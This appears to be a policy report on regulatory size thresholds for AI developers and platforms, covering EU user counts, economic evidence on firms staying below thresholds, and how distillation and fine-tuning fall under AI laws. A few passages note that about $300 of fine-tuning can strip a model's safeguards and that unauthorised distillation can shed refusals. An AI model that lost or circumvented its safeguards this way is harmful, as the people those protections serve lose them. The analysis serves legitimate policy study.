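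The same court decided a dispute about Stripchat, an adult video platform, on 14 October 2026. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Stripchat's owner, Technius, subtracted the 49 percent of visitors who had left after one page, which reduced its count to about 31 million. The Commission thought the data already excluded these visitors and used a figure of about 62 million. Technius later revised its estimate to 37 million, but the court judged the Commission's decision on the data available when it was made.

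Technius also argued that the law was too uncertain without a counting method. The court disagreed and said that platforms have some discretion to choose a reliable method. Technius had until about 24 December 2026 to appeal.

AI developers may have similar disputes about compute, which also has no standard counting method. The Stripchat judgment suggests that a developer couldn't avoid the AI Act merely because no standard method exists. It would need good records and a defensible estimate before the Commission asked for one.

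### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first AI chatbot in the law's top tier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the decision rested on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million monthly EU users, about three and a half times the threshold.

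In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, enough to meet the Digital Services Act's user threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the open question was whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a "search engine", a category that legislators wrote with lists of links in mind. The Commission had hoped to decide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*.

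OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to comply, roughly 14 months after it disclosed a figure far above the threshold. That delay may be tolerable for a service whose harms build up gradually. But frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a similar delay in a frontier safety law could let them release several generations of models before their duties apply.

The designation also applies to a service and doesn't bring OpenAI's other work under the DSA. A more capable model that OpenAI uses only for its own research isn't part of a search engine and adds no users to the count. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the questions the decision raises.

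The Straits Times's October 2026 list of gatekeepers included no specialist AI company. The DMA covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud services, so a chatbot could qualify. But if 2025 was ChatGPT's first year above 45 million users, the presumption of an entrenched position couldn't apply until after 2027. The Commission could act sooner only by making the case that OpenAI's position will foreseeably become entrenched.

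### The 10,000 business users in the AI Act

The AI Act uses one of the DMA's figures. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 operations. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion with no set threshold.

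The AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users is much easier to meet than the DMA's, which counts only active business users and also requires 45 million monthly users and three years above both figures. Ten thousand businesses each paying €20 a month for a model would bring in only €2.4 million a year, so a startup could reach the AI Act's threshold while still a small enterprise under EU law.

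Reaching 10,000 business customers, however, only creates a presumption about the model's market impact. That is one of several criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model. A provider must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 operations, but not when it signs up its ten-thousandth business customer. The low figure therefore burdens startups less than it first appears to, but it also does little to help the Commission find widely used models.

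### Reach as a sign of systemic risk

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of the six expert studies that the Joint Research Centre announced in October 2025, considers how the Commission could use reach. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This excludes people who only read text that a model wrote, since counting them would soon include almost everyone on the internet.

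The risks that concern Röttger and colleagues come mainly from bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question may have a trivial effect on each user, but the effect could matter if millions of people rely on it, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think such harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks of frontier models are. They also accept that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe.

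Röttger and colleagues would require whoever offers a model to users to report its number of monthly users, including companies that host other developers' models. A regulator would then add up the reports for each model. Suppose an open model has 2 million users on its developer's website and another 3 million across four hosting companies. The developer can see only its own 2 million, but the regulator would count 5 million, though it would count some people more than once. The total would exclude people who run the model on their own computers.

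Users are harder to count when a company connects a model to its own app through an application programming interface (API), because the model's host sees one customer even if the app has a million users. The proposal therefore also requires the app's operator to report. Röttger and colleagues consider downloads and social media mentions poor substitutes because neither measures how many people use a model in a given month.

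The study recommends using user numbers rather than revenue or headcount to decide who must report, because even small providers can serve many people. It suggests that a sensible reporting threshold would probably be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of providers. Reach would count as a sign of systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. Small hosting companies would therefore have to file some reports even if no model they offered entered the strict tier. The study does not settle whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

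Classifying models by reach would also apply the wrong duties to some of them. Röttger and colleagues note that protecting a model's weights and testing it for dangerous behaviour mainly address the risks of advanced capabilities. A popular but weak chatbot might need checks for political bias far more than protection against theft. The researchers warn that adding such models could stretch the regulator's staff and distract from the most severe risks.

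### Where the comparison with platforms fails

User counts suit the two platform laws because the harm they address depends on how many people use a platform. A marketplace with few customers can't impose unfair terms on many businesses, and a false claim does little damage on a site with few visitors. Some harms from AI also grow with the number of users, including the biases that Röttger and colleagues describe.

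The harms that frontier safety duties address mostly don't depend on how many users a model has. If a model can help make a biological weapon, one malicious user is enough, so a model with 10,000 users may be as dangerous in that respect as one with 100 million. Developers can also lose control of a model or have it stolen before release, when it has almost no official users, and a law based on user numbers alone would impose no duties at that stage.

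Early designation can't easily fill that gap. The Commission could see TikTok growing and act before it became even stronger, because app stores, advertisers and users provided evidence of its growth. There is little such evidence for an unreleased model. To designate it in time, a regulator would need the developer to report its training plans, and that reporting duty would again require a compute or spending threshold.

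The DMA's procedures are easier to apply to AI than its numbers. A rebuttable presumption lets legislators choose a simple threshold without treating every company above it as dangerous, and a power to designate companies below the threshold discourages them from staying just under it. The AI Act already has both. In the FRONTIER Act, a low-revenue laboratory stays in the lowest tier even if officials have good evidence that its model is dangerous, because nobody has the power to move it up.

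These procedures are expensive, though. The Commission has to defend its decisions in court, and ByteDance's case was still unresolved more than three years after its designation. Companies must normally comply with a designation while they challenge it. ByteDance can afford to do both, but a forty-person startup whose model has just passed 10^25 operations probably can't, and may accept the strict tier even if it has a good case for leaving it. A cheap first review by the regulator would help such a startup more than the right to a court challenge that takes several years.

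## What older size thresholds show about cliff effects

Very few companies come near the thresholds in Europe's platform laws, so economists can't use those laws to measure how many firms hold back their growth to stay exempt. Labour, securities and banking laws also use size thresholds, and enough firms approach them for economists to estimate what crossing one costs. Most studies of these thresholds find that firms react, but economists disagree about how strongly, and about whether firms stay small or only report a smaller figure.

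### How bunching reveals a cost

Suppose a law imposes new duties on firms with 50 or more employees. If the duties cost nothing, there should be almost as many firms with 50 employees as with 49. If they are expensive, some firms that would have grown to 52 or 55 will stop at 49, leaving a cluster just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Economists use firms far from the threshold, or data from earlier years, to estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the law, and then compare those estimates with the actual numbers.

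The width of the gap indicates how much the duties cost. A firm that would have had 51 employees loses little profit by stopping at 49, while one that would have had 80 loses a lot. For a firm somewhere between those sizes, the lost profit equals the cost of the duties. If that firm would have had 58 employees, and the nine extra workers would have added €10,000 a year in profit, the duties cost it about €10,000 a year.

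This method measures a rule's cost to the firm but not its value to workers, investors or the public. It works best close to the threshold, so it can miss founders who never tried to grow because the rule discouraged them. It also depends on firms reporting their size honestly.

### France's duties at 50 employees

The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

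Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates cover manufacturing, which had about 200,000 firms. They assumed that abler managers run larger firms and that each manager chooses the number of employees, n, that gives the most profit:

- up to 49 employees, profit = α·f(n) − w·n
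- from 50 employees, profit = α·f(n) − τ·w·n − F

Here α is the manager's ability, f(n) is how output depends on the number of workers, and w is the wage. The duties can add a fixed cost, F, and can raise the cost of every worker by the factor τ. A fixed cost mainly creates a cluster and a gap in the size distribution around the threshold, whereas a cost per worker also makes every firm above the threshold smaller.

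Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties add 2.3 percent to the cost of each worker. They also estimate a negative fixed cost of about −0.94 of one worker's yearly wage, which they think may reflect small efficiency gains from required record-keeping. For a firm with 50 employees, the total is 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, which is less than €7,000 at the average wage they use. A firm with 500 employees pays more than ten workers' yearly wages. The increase at 50 employees is therefore small, and most of the cost comes as firms grow beyond that.

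Even this small step seems to affect firms' decisions. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52. The model implies that firms that would otherwise have had up to about 58 employees stay below the threshold. A firm near its most profitable size gains little from its last few workers, so it can choose to do without them to avoid even a modest cost.

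The 2.3 percent figure depends on an assumption about how quickly extra workers become less productive as a firm grows, and other plausible assumptions give 0.7 to 5.9 percent. The estimate also varies by industry, from 0.8 percent in business services to 3.5 percent in transport, which Banque de France thinks is most likely due to industry-specific rules.

In their main case, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost France 3.4 percent of GDP. Much of that loss comes from unemployment, because French wages don't fall enough to offset the cost of the duties. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3 percent, almost all of it from compliance and only 0.02 percent from workers being in the wrong firms. Garicano and colleagues count compliance costs as waste because they found no sign that workers accepted lower wages in exchange for the protections, but they acknowledge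 that a safety committee might save public money by preventing accidents.

These figures are a poor guide to what a revenue threshold for AI developers would cost an economy. A few laboratories with well-paid staff wouldn't cause unemployment on that scale, and the cost of a safety framework doesn't rise with each new employee. The French study is more useful as evidence that a small increase in regulatory burden at a threshold can change the behaviour of firms close to it.

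### Effects on innovation

A firm that doesn't want to grow has less reason to invent things. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, looks for this effect by matching patents to 182,347 French firms that started with between 10 and 100 employees. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, then rises again more slowly above 50.

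Firms near the threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to the law, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how 20,640 manufacturing exporters responded when foreign demand for their products rose. A car exporter that already sold to China, for example, gained more from China's boom than one that sold elsewhere. On average, a 10 percent increase in market size led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than firms farther from the threshold, which is better evidence that the law discourages innovation.

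Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties work like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce economy-wide innovation by 5.7 percent. That would lower France's yearly growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The innovation estimate is imprecise. When they allowed for statistical uncertainty in the size of the tax, the middle half of their results ranged from about 1 to 10.5 percent.

About four fifths of the loss comes from firms innovating less at a given size, mostly firms above the threshold. They keep paying the implicit tax as they grow, so each successful invention is worth less to them. A fixed compliance cost wouldn't have this effect, because a developer doesn't pay for its framework again when its revenue doubles.

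The dip below 50 employees is also barely visible for the 10% of patents most cited by later inventors. A small improvement might add three workers and bring the firm just over the threshold, while a breakthrough could take it so far past the threshold that the duties matter little. If AI developers behave similarly, a revenue threshold would do little to discourage a laboratory that expects its next model to increase revenue from $300 million to $3 billion. It could matter more to a company making small improvements to an established product.

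### Real shrinkage, misreporting and split companies

The cluster of firms at 49 employees may partly reflect false reporting. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, from the research institute IPP, reports that the cluster disappears when researchers calculate headcount from administrative data on all employees instead of using the number the employer declared. The legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't public, so in practice enforcement depends on the declared number. Firms also seem to risk little by declaring a false number.

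Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, conclude that a large proportion of French employers manipulate the size they declare to the tax authorities. Their comparisons of firms on either side of the regulatory threshold suggest that crossing it may have only limited effects on performance or growth. If they are right, the duties that apply above the threshold cost the French economy less than estimated in studies that assumed full compliance.

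Garicano and colleagues doubted that underreporting explained much, citing heavy fines, possible prison sentences, and more than 2,000 inspectors. Their check with employee records still showed a drop at 50 employees, though less clearly than the tax data. They also found that investment per worker rises just below the threshold, as it would if firms bought machines instead of hiring. But it would also rise if firms reported their investment correctly and left out some of their workers.

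The cluster of firms at 49 employees is therefore weak evidence that firms stop growing. The drop in patenting is harder to explain by misreporting. Larger firms usually patent more, so if firms with 55 employees reported 49, average patenting just below the threshold should rise, unless the firms that misreport patent unusually little.

Firms could also avoid the duties by splitting into smaller companies. An owner with 60 employees might put 30 in each of two subsidiaries. Garicano and colleagues found a drop at 50 employees among independent firms as well as subsidiaries, so splitting can't explain the whole pattern. But the drop was smaller when they counted employees by corporate group, which suggests that some groups had divided their staff to avoid the duties.

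### American disclosure and bank rules

Several US disclosure rules depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders can trade. One is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a listed company to test its controls over financial reporting and have an outside auditor check them. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016), much of the cost of complying is fixed and falls hardest on small firms. Regulators repeatedly delayed the requirement for companies with a float below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's check.

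Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the delay as a natural experiment, comparing companies that could wait with companies that had to comply. Compliance made companies report their earnings more cautiously, which was one of the law's aims. But it also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied three rules with float thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, they compared the number of companies just below each threshold with the pattern in the years before the rule, and found significant bunching at all three. The working-paper version estimates the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of market value for the median public company.

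A company can lower its float without shrinking its business, for example by borrowing money instead of selling shares. Bunching in float is therefore even weaker evidence of lost growth than bunching in headcount. Borrowing may, however, leave the company with more debt than it would otherwise have chosen.

Rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies, according to Ewens and colleagues. These costs affect a private company's decision to go public more than a listed company's decision to leave the stock market. The Cato Institute suggests that this is because companies pay some of the costs once, at the start, and can't recover them by leaving. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) describes France's rule similarly, as a one-time cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees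 plus a tax in each later period.

Frontier safety duties probably also carry both initial and ongoing costs. Writing the first framework and setting up an incident reporting system take more work than updating them. A developer approaching the threshold for the first time therefore has more reason to keep below it than one that has already complied for a year.

Evidence from banking suggests that companies' own estimates can overstate the cost of regulation. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act put extra duties on American banks at $10 billion in assets and more at $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) inferred the costs of these duties from how banks clustered below the thresholds, and found them substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. A bank that complains about a rule may still choose to grow past the threshold,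 and its choice is better evidence of what the rule costs.

### What happens without an exemption

Giving every company the same duties, instead of exempting small ones, removes the cliff but leaves small companies paying the fixed costs. For example, RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that audits already cost small American companies a larger share of their money than large ones before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and that the difference grew afterwards, especially for small companies covered by section 404 of the act.

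According to RAND figures reported in the business magazine CFO, audit fees rose from 0.29 to 0.56 percent of revenue among companies with a market value between $75 million and $250 million. Companies in the same group that didn't file a report on their controls spent 0.39 percent in 2004, so Section 404 probably accounts for only part of the increase. Even 0.56 percent is modest for a company with healthy profits. RAND found both good and bad effects on small companies and couldn't tell which would matter more.

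A frontier AI rule with no revenue exemption wouldn't affect most small companies if it kept a compute threshold. At 10^26 operations, the smallest covered developer would have spent about $70 million on chips by Heim and Koessler's estimate. If its duties cost $5 million a year, they would equal about 7 percent of its chip spending. At the EU's threshold of 10^25, where the chips cost about $7 million, the same duties would equal about 71 percent. Removing the revenue exemption would therefore burden the smallest covered developers much less if the threshold were 10^26 than if it were 10^25.

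Legislators could also apply cheap duties, such as incident reports, to developers of every size and exempt small developers only from expensive ones, such as audits. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act partly do this.

### A worked example at $500 million

There is little public evidence on what frontier safety duties cost, and California and New York chose the $500 million threshold without an estimate of that cost. The banking study suggests that legislators should treat developers' own estimates with caution.

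The following example assumes that crossing $500 million in yearly revenue costs a developer $5 million a year, and that the developer earns 20 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales. That cost is 1 percent of revenue at the threshold, almost twice the share that the companies in CFO's example spent on audit fees.

A developer that could earn $510 million would lose $2 million in profit by limiting its sales to $500 million, but would save $5 million in duties. It would be $3 million better off. A developer that could earn $550 million would give up $10 million to save $5 million, so it should keep growing. The break-even point is:

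$500 million + (yearly cost of duties ÷ profit margin) = $500 million + ($5 million ÷ 0.2) = $525 million

Only developers that could earn between $500 million and $525 million gain by keeping their revenue below the threshold. The table shows how long a growing developer would take to pass through that range, and what happens if the duties cost ten times as much.

| Assumed yearly cost of duties | Revenue range where holding back pays | Time to pass through it when growing 30% a year | Time when growing tenfold a year |
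|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $500 million to $525 million | About 10 weeks | About 8 days |
| $50 million | $500 million to $750 million | About 18 months | About 9 weeks |

The three state laws use revenue for a whole calendar year, so a developer only has a reason to keep its revenue down if its total for the year would fall between $500 million and $525 million. A developer that grows 30 percent a year will earn between $500 million and $650 million in its first year above the threshold. If it is equally likely to be at any point in its growth when the year ends, it has about a 19 percent chance of earning less than $525 million that year. For a developer that grows tenfold in a year, the chance is about 2 percent.

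At $50 million a year, the slower developer would always be in the range in its first year above the threshold, and would have a slightly better than even chance of still being there in its second. The cliff would then be a serious problem for ordinary software companies that grow steadily, but would still affect few of the fastest-growing laboratories.

Paperwork alone is unlikely to cost $50 million, but a duty that delayed releases might. A developer with $500 million in revenue and a 20 percent margin makes about $8 million a month in profit, so a rule would have to stop all its sales for six months to cost it $50 million directly. A shorter delay could be just as expensive if customers moved to a rival and didn't return. Current state laws mainly require documents, reports and, in Illinois, audits, so they are much closer to the $5 million case than a licensing system would be.

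The result also depends heavily on the profit from the last few sales, which can be lower than average. If a developer discounts its final contracts so heavily that it earns only 5 cents of profit per dollar of revenue from them, duties costing $5 million would give it a reason to stay under the threshold until its potential revenue reached $600 million. The French firms illustrate this, because some did without up to nine workers to avoid a cost of less than €14,000 a year.

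Investors give developers a reason not to hold their revenue below a threshold. If investors value a developer at 20 times its revenue, giving up $10 million in sales could lower its market value by $200 million. A founder who needs to raise money won't accept that to save $5 million. This matters less to an established company whose investors care more about current profits.

### Staying below a compute or spending threshold

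Training compute is the easiest of the four measures to deliberately keep below a threshold. A developer chooses the size of a training run in advance and can stop it at any point, whereas revenue and user numbers also depend on customers. Suppose a model's error falls by 10 percent each time training compute increases tenfold. A developer that had planned to use 1.1×10^26 operations could stop at 9.9×10^25 to stay below a threshold of 10^26, with only about 0.5 percent more error.

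A developer that had planned to use 10^27 operations would give up much more. Staying just below 10^26 would raise its model's error by about 11 percent, which could leave it well behind its rivals. As with revenue, the temptation to stay below the threshold is strongest for companies that would barely cross it. Under the state laws, the temptation is also stronger for a company that already has more than $500 million in revenue, because it would avoid the main duties as well as the basic ones.

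Developers also control their spending, but cutting it usually costs more than complying with the duties. A laboratory that is $100 million above a spending threshold would have to give up $100 million of research to avoid duties that cost perhaps $5 million. It might instead rent chips rather than buy them. Under the FRONTIER Act, buying $900 million of chips adds the full price to the laboratory's total immediately, while renting similar chips from month to month would add the cost gradually. American companies do something similar when they reduce their float by borrowing instead of selling shares.

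The French dispute over headcount suggests that developers might first try to avoid a compute threshold by counting favourably, since this wouldn't require them to make their models any weaker. There is no standard method for counting compute, so a company close to the threshold could leave out a failed run, or the compute it used to generate training data, and claim that the law allowed it.

Nobody could use the methods economists used in France to detect AI developers staying just below a threshold. The French estimates drew on hundreds of thousands of firms, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Outside estimates of compute, such as Epoch AI's, are also too rough to distinguish a model trained with 9×10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1×10^26.

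A compute figure just below a threshold also doesn't show that a developer chose the size of its training run for legal reasons. Inflection, for example, reported that Inflection-2.5 was slightly below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but its motive is unknown from that figure alone. Proof would probably have to come from a developer's planning documents or from an employee.

### Ways to soften a cliff

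A law can introduce duties one at a time as developers grow. Suppose legislators replaced a single $5 million compliance cost at $500 million in revenue with five costs of $1 million each, at $500 million, $600 million and so on up to $900 million. With a 20 percent profit margin, each threshold would give developers a reason to limit sales only if their revenue would otherwise be less than $5 million above it. If developers were spread evenly across these revenue levels, just as many would limit their sales as under the single threshold, but together they would give up 80 percent less in sales.

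Some duties are hard to divide this way. Publishing only part of a safety framework, for example, wouldn't be useful. But a law could require a full audit every three years from smaller developers and every year from larger ones, or start with an audit of weight security and add other topics later. It could also base a regulator's fee on revenue above the threshold, so a developer that had just crossed it would pay almost nothing.

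A phase-in period gives a company time to hire staff and prepare before its duties begin. The JOBS Act of 2012 similarly exempted newly listed American companies from some financial reporting to encourage companies to go public, according to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. Europe's Digital Services Act lets companies that outgrow its small-enterprise limits keep their exemption for a year.

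A year may be too long for frontier AI. A developer growing tenfold a year that crossed $500 million at the start would reach $5 billion by the end, and could release several models in between. The FRONTIER Act's 90 days fits the industry's pace better. That is enough time to hire an auditor, and a developer that already tests its models should be able to write a framework by then.

Averaging revenue over several years makes it harder to avoid a threshold by moving sales from December to January. Under a one-year test, a developer with revenue of $502 million can get down to $500 million by postponing $2 million in sales. If its three-year average is $502 million, it has to postpone $6 million. Averaging also makes companies less likely to move in or out of the strict tier because of one unusual year.

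However, an average is slow to reflect growth. A developer with revenue of $20 million, $200 million and $900 million in successive years has an average of about $373 million, so a $500 million threshold based on the average would still exempt it. A one-year test would cover it the following January. The FRONTIER Act uses a 36-month window but reduces this problem by setting a low revenue threshold and checking it every month. For a law aimed at severe risks, covering a fast-growing developer late is probably worse than letting a slow-growing one postpone a few contracts.

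A threshold fixed in dollars becomes stricter as prices rise. With inflation of 3 percent a year, $500 million in five years will buy what about $431 million buys today. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million cost floor for consumer prices. Such an adjustment would be fair to a slow-growing company, but it matters little for a developer growing 30 percent a year, which would get from $431 million to $500 million in about seven months. Compute thresholds have a different problem, because consumer prices don't measure chip costs or training efficiency.

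Counting a whole corporate group together removes most of the benefit of splitting a company. France mostly applies its duties to each firm separately, which may be why some groups seem to have divided their staff among several firms. The three states already count affiliates' revenue, but they don't require developers to file the revenue or compute figures that determine their tier, so a false or favorably calculated figure could go unnoticed. If every frontier developer had to report both figures each year and explain how it calculated them, the regulator could check the figures closest to a threshold. This would add little work for a developer that already has to estimate its compute and close its accounts.

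## Distilled and fine-tuned models under each law

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by building on a model that another company has already trained. Most of the computing behind the new model, called a derivative model, then appears in the other company's total. Legislators have tried several ways of assigning responsibility for derivative models, and under most of them a small firm with a strong derivative has few or no duties.

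### How fine-tuning and distillation work

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. A hospital group might download an open model and train it on a few thousand medical letters so that it writes letters in the same style. This makes small adjustments to the weights, and the model keeps nearly everything it learned before.

Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 4.2×10^20 operations, or 1/15,000 as many. At Heim and Koessler's price, the chips for the fine-tuning cost about $300.

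Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a strong model called the teacher. The developer writes a large set of questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns the intermediate steps too. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, which carry more information than the chosen word alone.

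A student model learns quickly because it trains mostly on worked solutions from a teacher model that has already learned to reason. A model trained from scratch has to learn reasoning from a huge amount of internet text, most of which contains little of it. Students are also rarely untrained at the start. Developers often use an open model as the student, and distillation is then a kind of fine-tuning on examples written by another model. This overlap is a problem for the laws because several of them treat distillation and fine-tuning differently.

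Developers have other ways to get more ability from less counted compute, several of which *Beyond Training* describes.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek provided the best-known demonstration of distillation. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours at a cost of $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

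In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by further training the base version of V3. It then used R1 to prepare most of a set of about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. According to DeepSeek's report on R1, the fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scored 62.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning instead of on R1's examples, the model solved 47 percent of the mathematics problems.

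The distillation took very little computing. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the 32-billion-parameter student model processed 8 billion tokens. That would take about 1.5×10^21 operations, or roughly $1,100 of chip time at Heim and Koessler's price, plus the cost of preparing the examples.

The developer reported these scores itself, and they cover subjects where answers are easy to check, which suits this kind of training. Some of the student models' ability also came from their original training by Alibaba and Meta. The scores don't show that a student model would acquire the abilities that most worry legislators, such as helping someone design a pathogen. Those abilities may depend on broad knowledge that a small model has less room to store.

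### Anthropic's claims about its rivals

DeepSeek distilled its own model, as many laboratories do. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that the accusation added to American concerns about Chinese firms gaining an improper edge.

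| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by AI agents, and tool use |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies |

Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic attributes each campaign with "high confidence", citing network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners.

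Anthropic's post is much better evidence of how much the three rival laboratories tried to copy Claude than of how much they gained. Anthropic asserts that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it reports no comparison of a student model trained with and without Claude's answers. It summarises its evidence without publishing the logs. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and supports export controls on chips, and it uses the accusation to argue that the controls work better than Chinese progress suggests.

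If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they totaled 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Training a model as large as V3 on all of them would take about 6×10^21 operations, which would add very little toward a compute threshold, regardless of what the student model learned.

Anthropic also argues that models distilled this way probably lose the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a student model learns from the outputs its developer collects from the teacher, and a developer who wants coding skill has no need to collect refusals. But the same concern applies to much ordinary fine-tuning. *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning can remove protections built into a model, though controls on the hosting platform may survive.

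### SB 1047's line for fine-tuned models

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, as recorded in AGORA, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would also have become a developer if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and the computing cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version that had only the compute threshold.

The cost test would have made no difference at first. At Heim and Koessler's price, 3×10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so anyone who reached the compute threshold would already have passed the $10 million cost threshold. The test would have exempted someone only after computing prices fell by more than half. At the pace Heim and Koessler expect, that would take a little over two years.

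When fine-tuning fell below the thresholds, the bill left part of the responsibility with the original developer. The developer's safety protocol had to describe how its tests would assess changes others might make after training, including removing safeguards. The developer's duty of reasonable care extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies combined with other software.

It counted a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and about $21 million, but not for $300 of fine-tuning that removed the model's safeguards. This looks like a drafting error, because a small malicious group could afford only the cheap modifications.

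These rules did not cover distillation into a separate model, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or one of its derivatives, and a distilled model has its own weights.

### The Commission's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, a question the AI Act left open. The basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

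The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because the compute needed for a given modification rises with the size of the model. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes ten times as many operations as fine-tuning one with 7 billion parameters on the same data. The same modification could therefore exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one.

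This sets a very high threshold for modifying the largest models. To become the provider of a modified version of a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, a company would have to add about 6.7×10^25, more than six times what it takes to reach the EU's strict tier from scratch. If the company can't learn or estimate the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24, which in this example is twenty times lower. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, and a developer that keeps it secret can leave the firms that build on its model facing the lower threshold.

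A company that modifies a model with systemic risk beyond the threshold takes on all the strict duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. For other general-purpose models, the new provider's duties apply only to its own changes. For example, it must document the new training data.

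Very few companies are likely to modify a model enough to become providers. The guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said many European businesses modify existing models and "should not be unduly burdened" for small changes.

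The rule protects those businesses well, but the share of compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes risk. The $300 fine-tuning job that removes safeguards uses a tiny share. A company could argue that its modification used less than a third of the original model's training compute even when the model has become much more dangerous, and the Commission would have to rely on its basic test of significant change.

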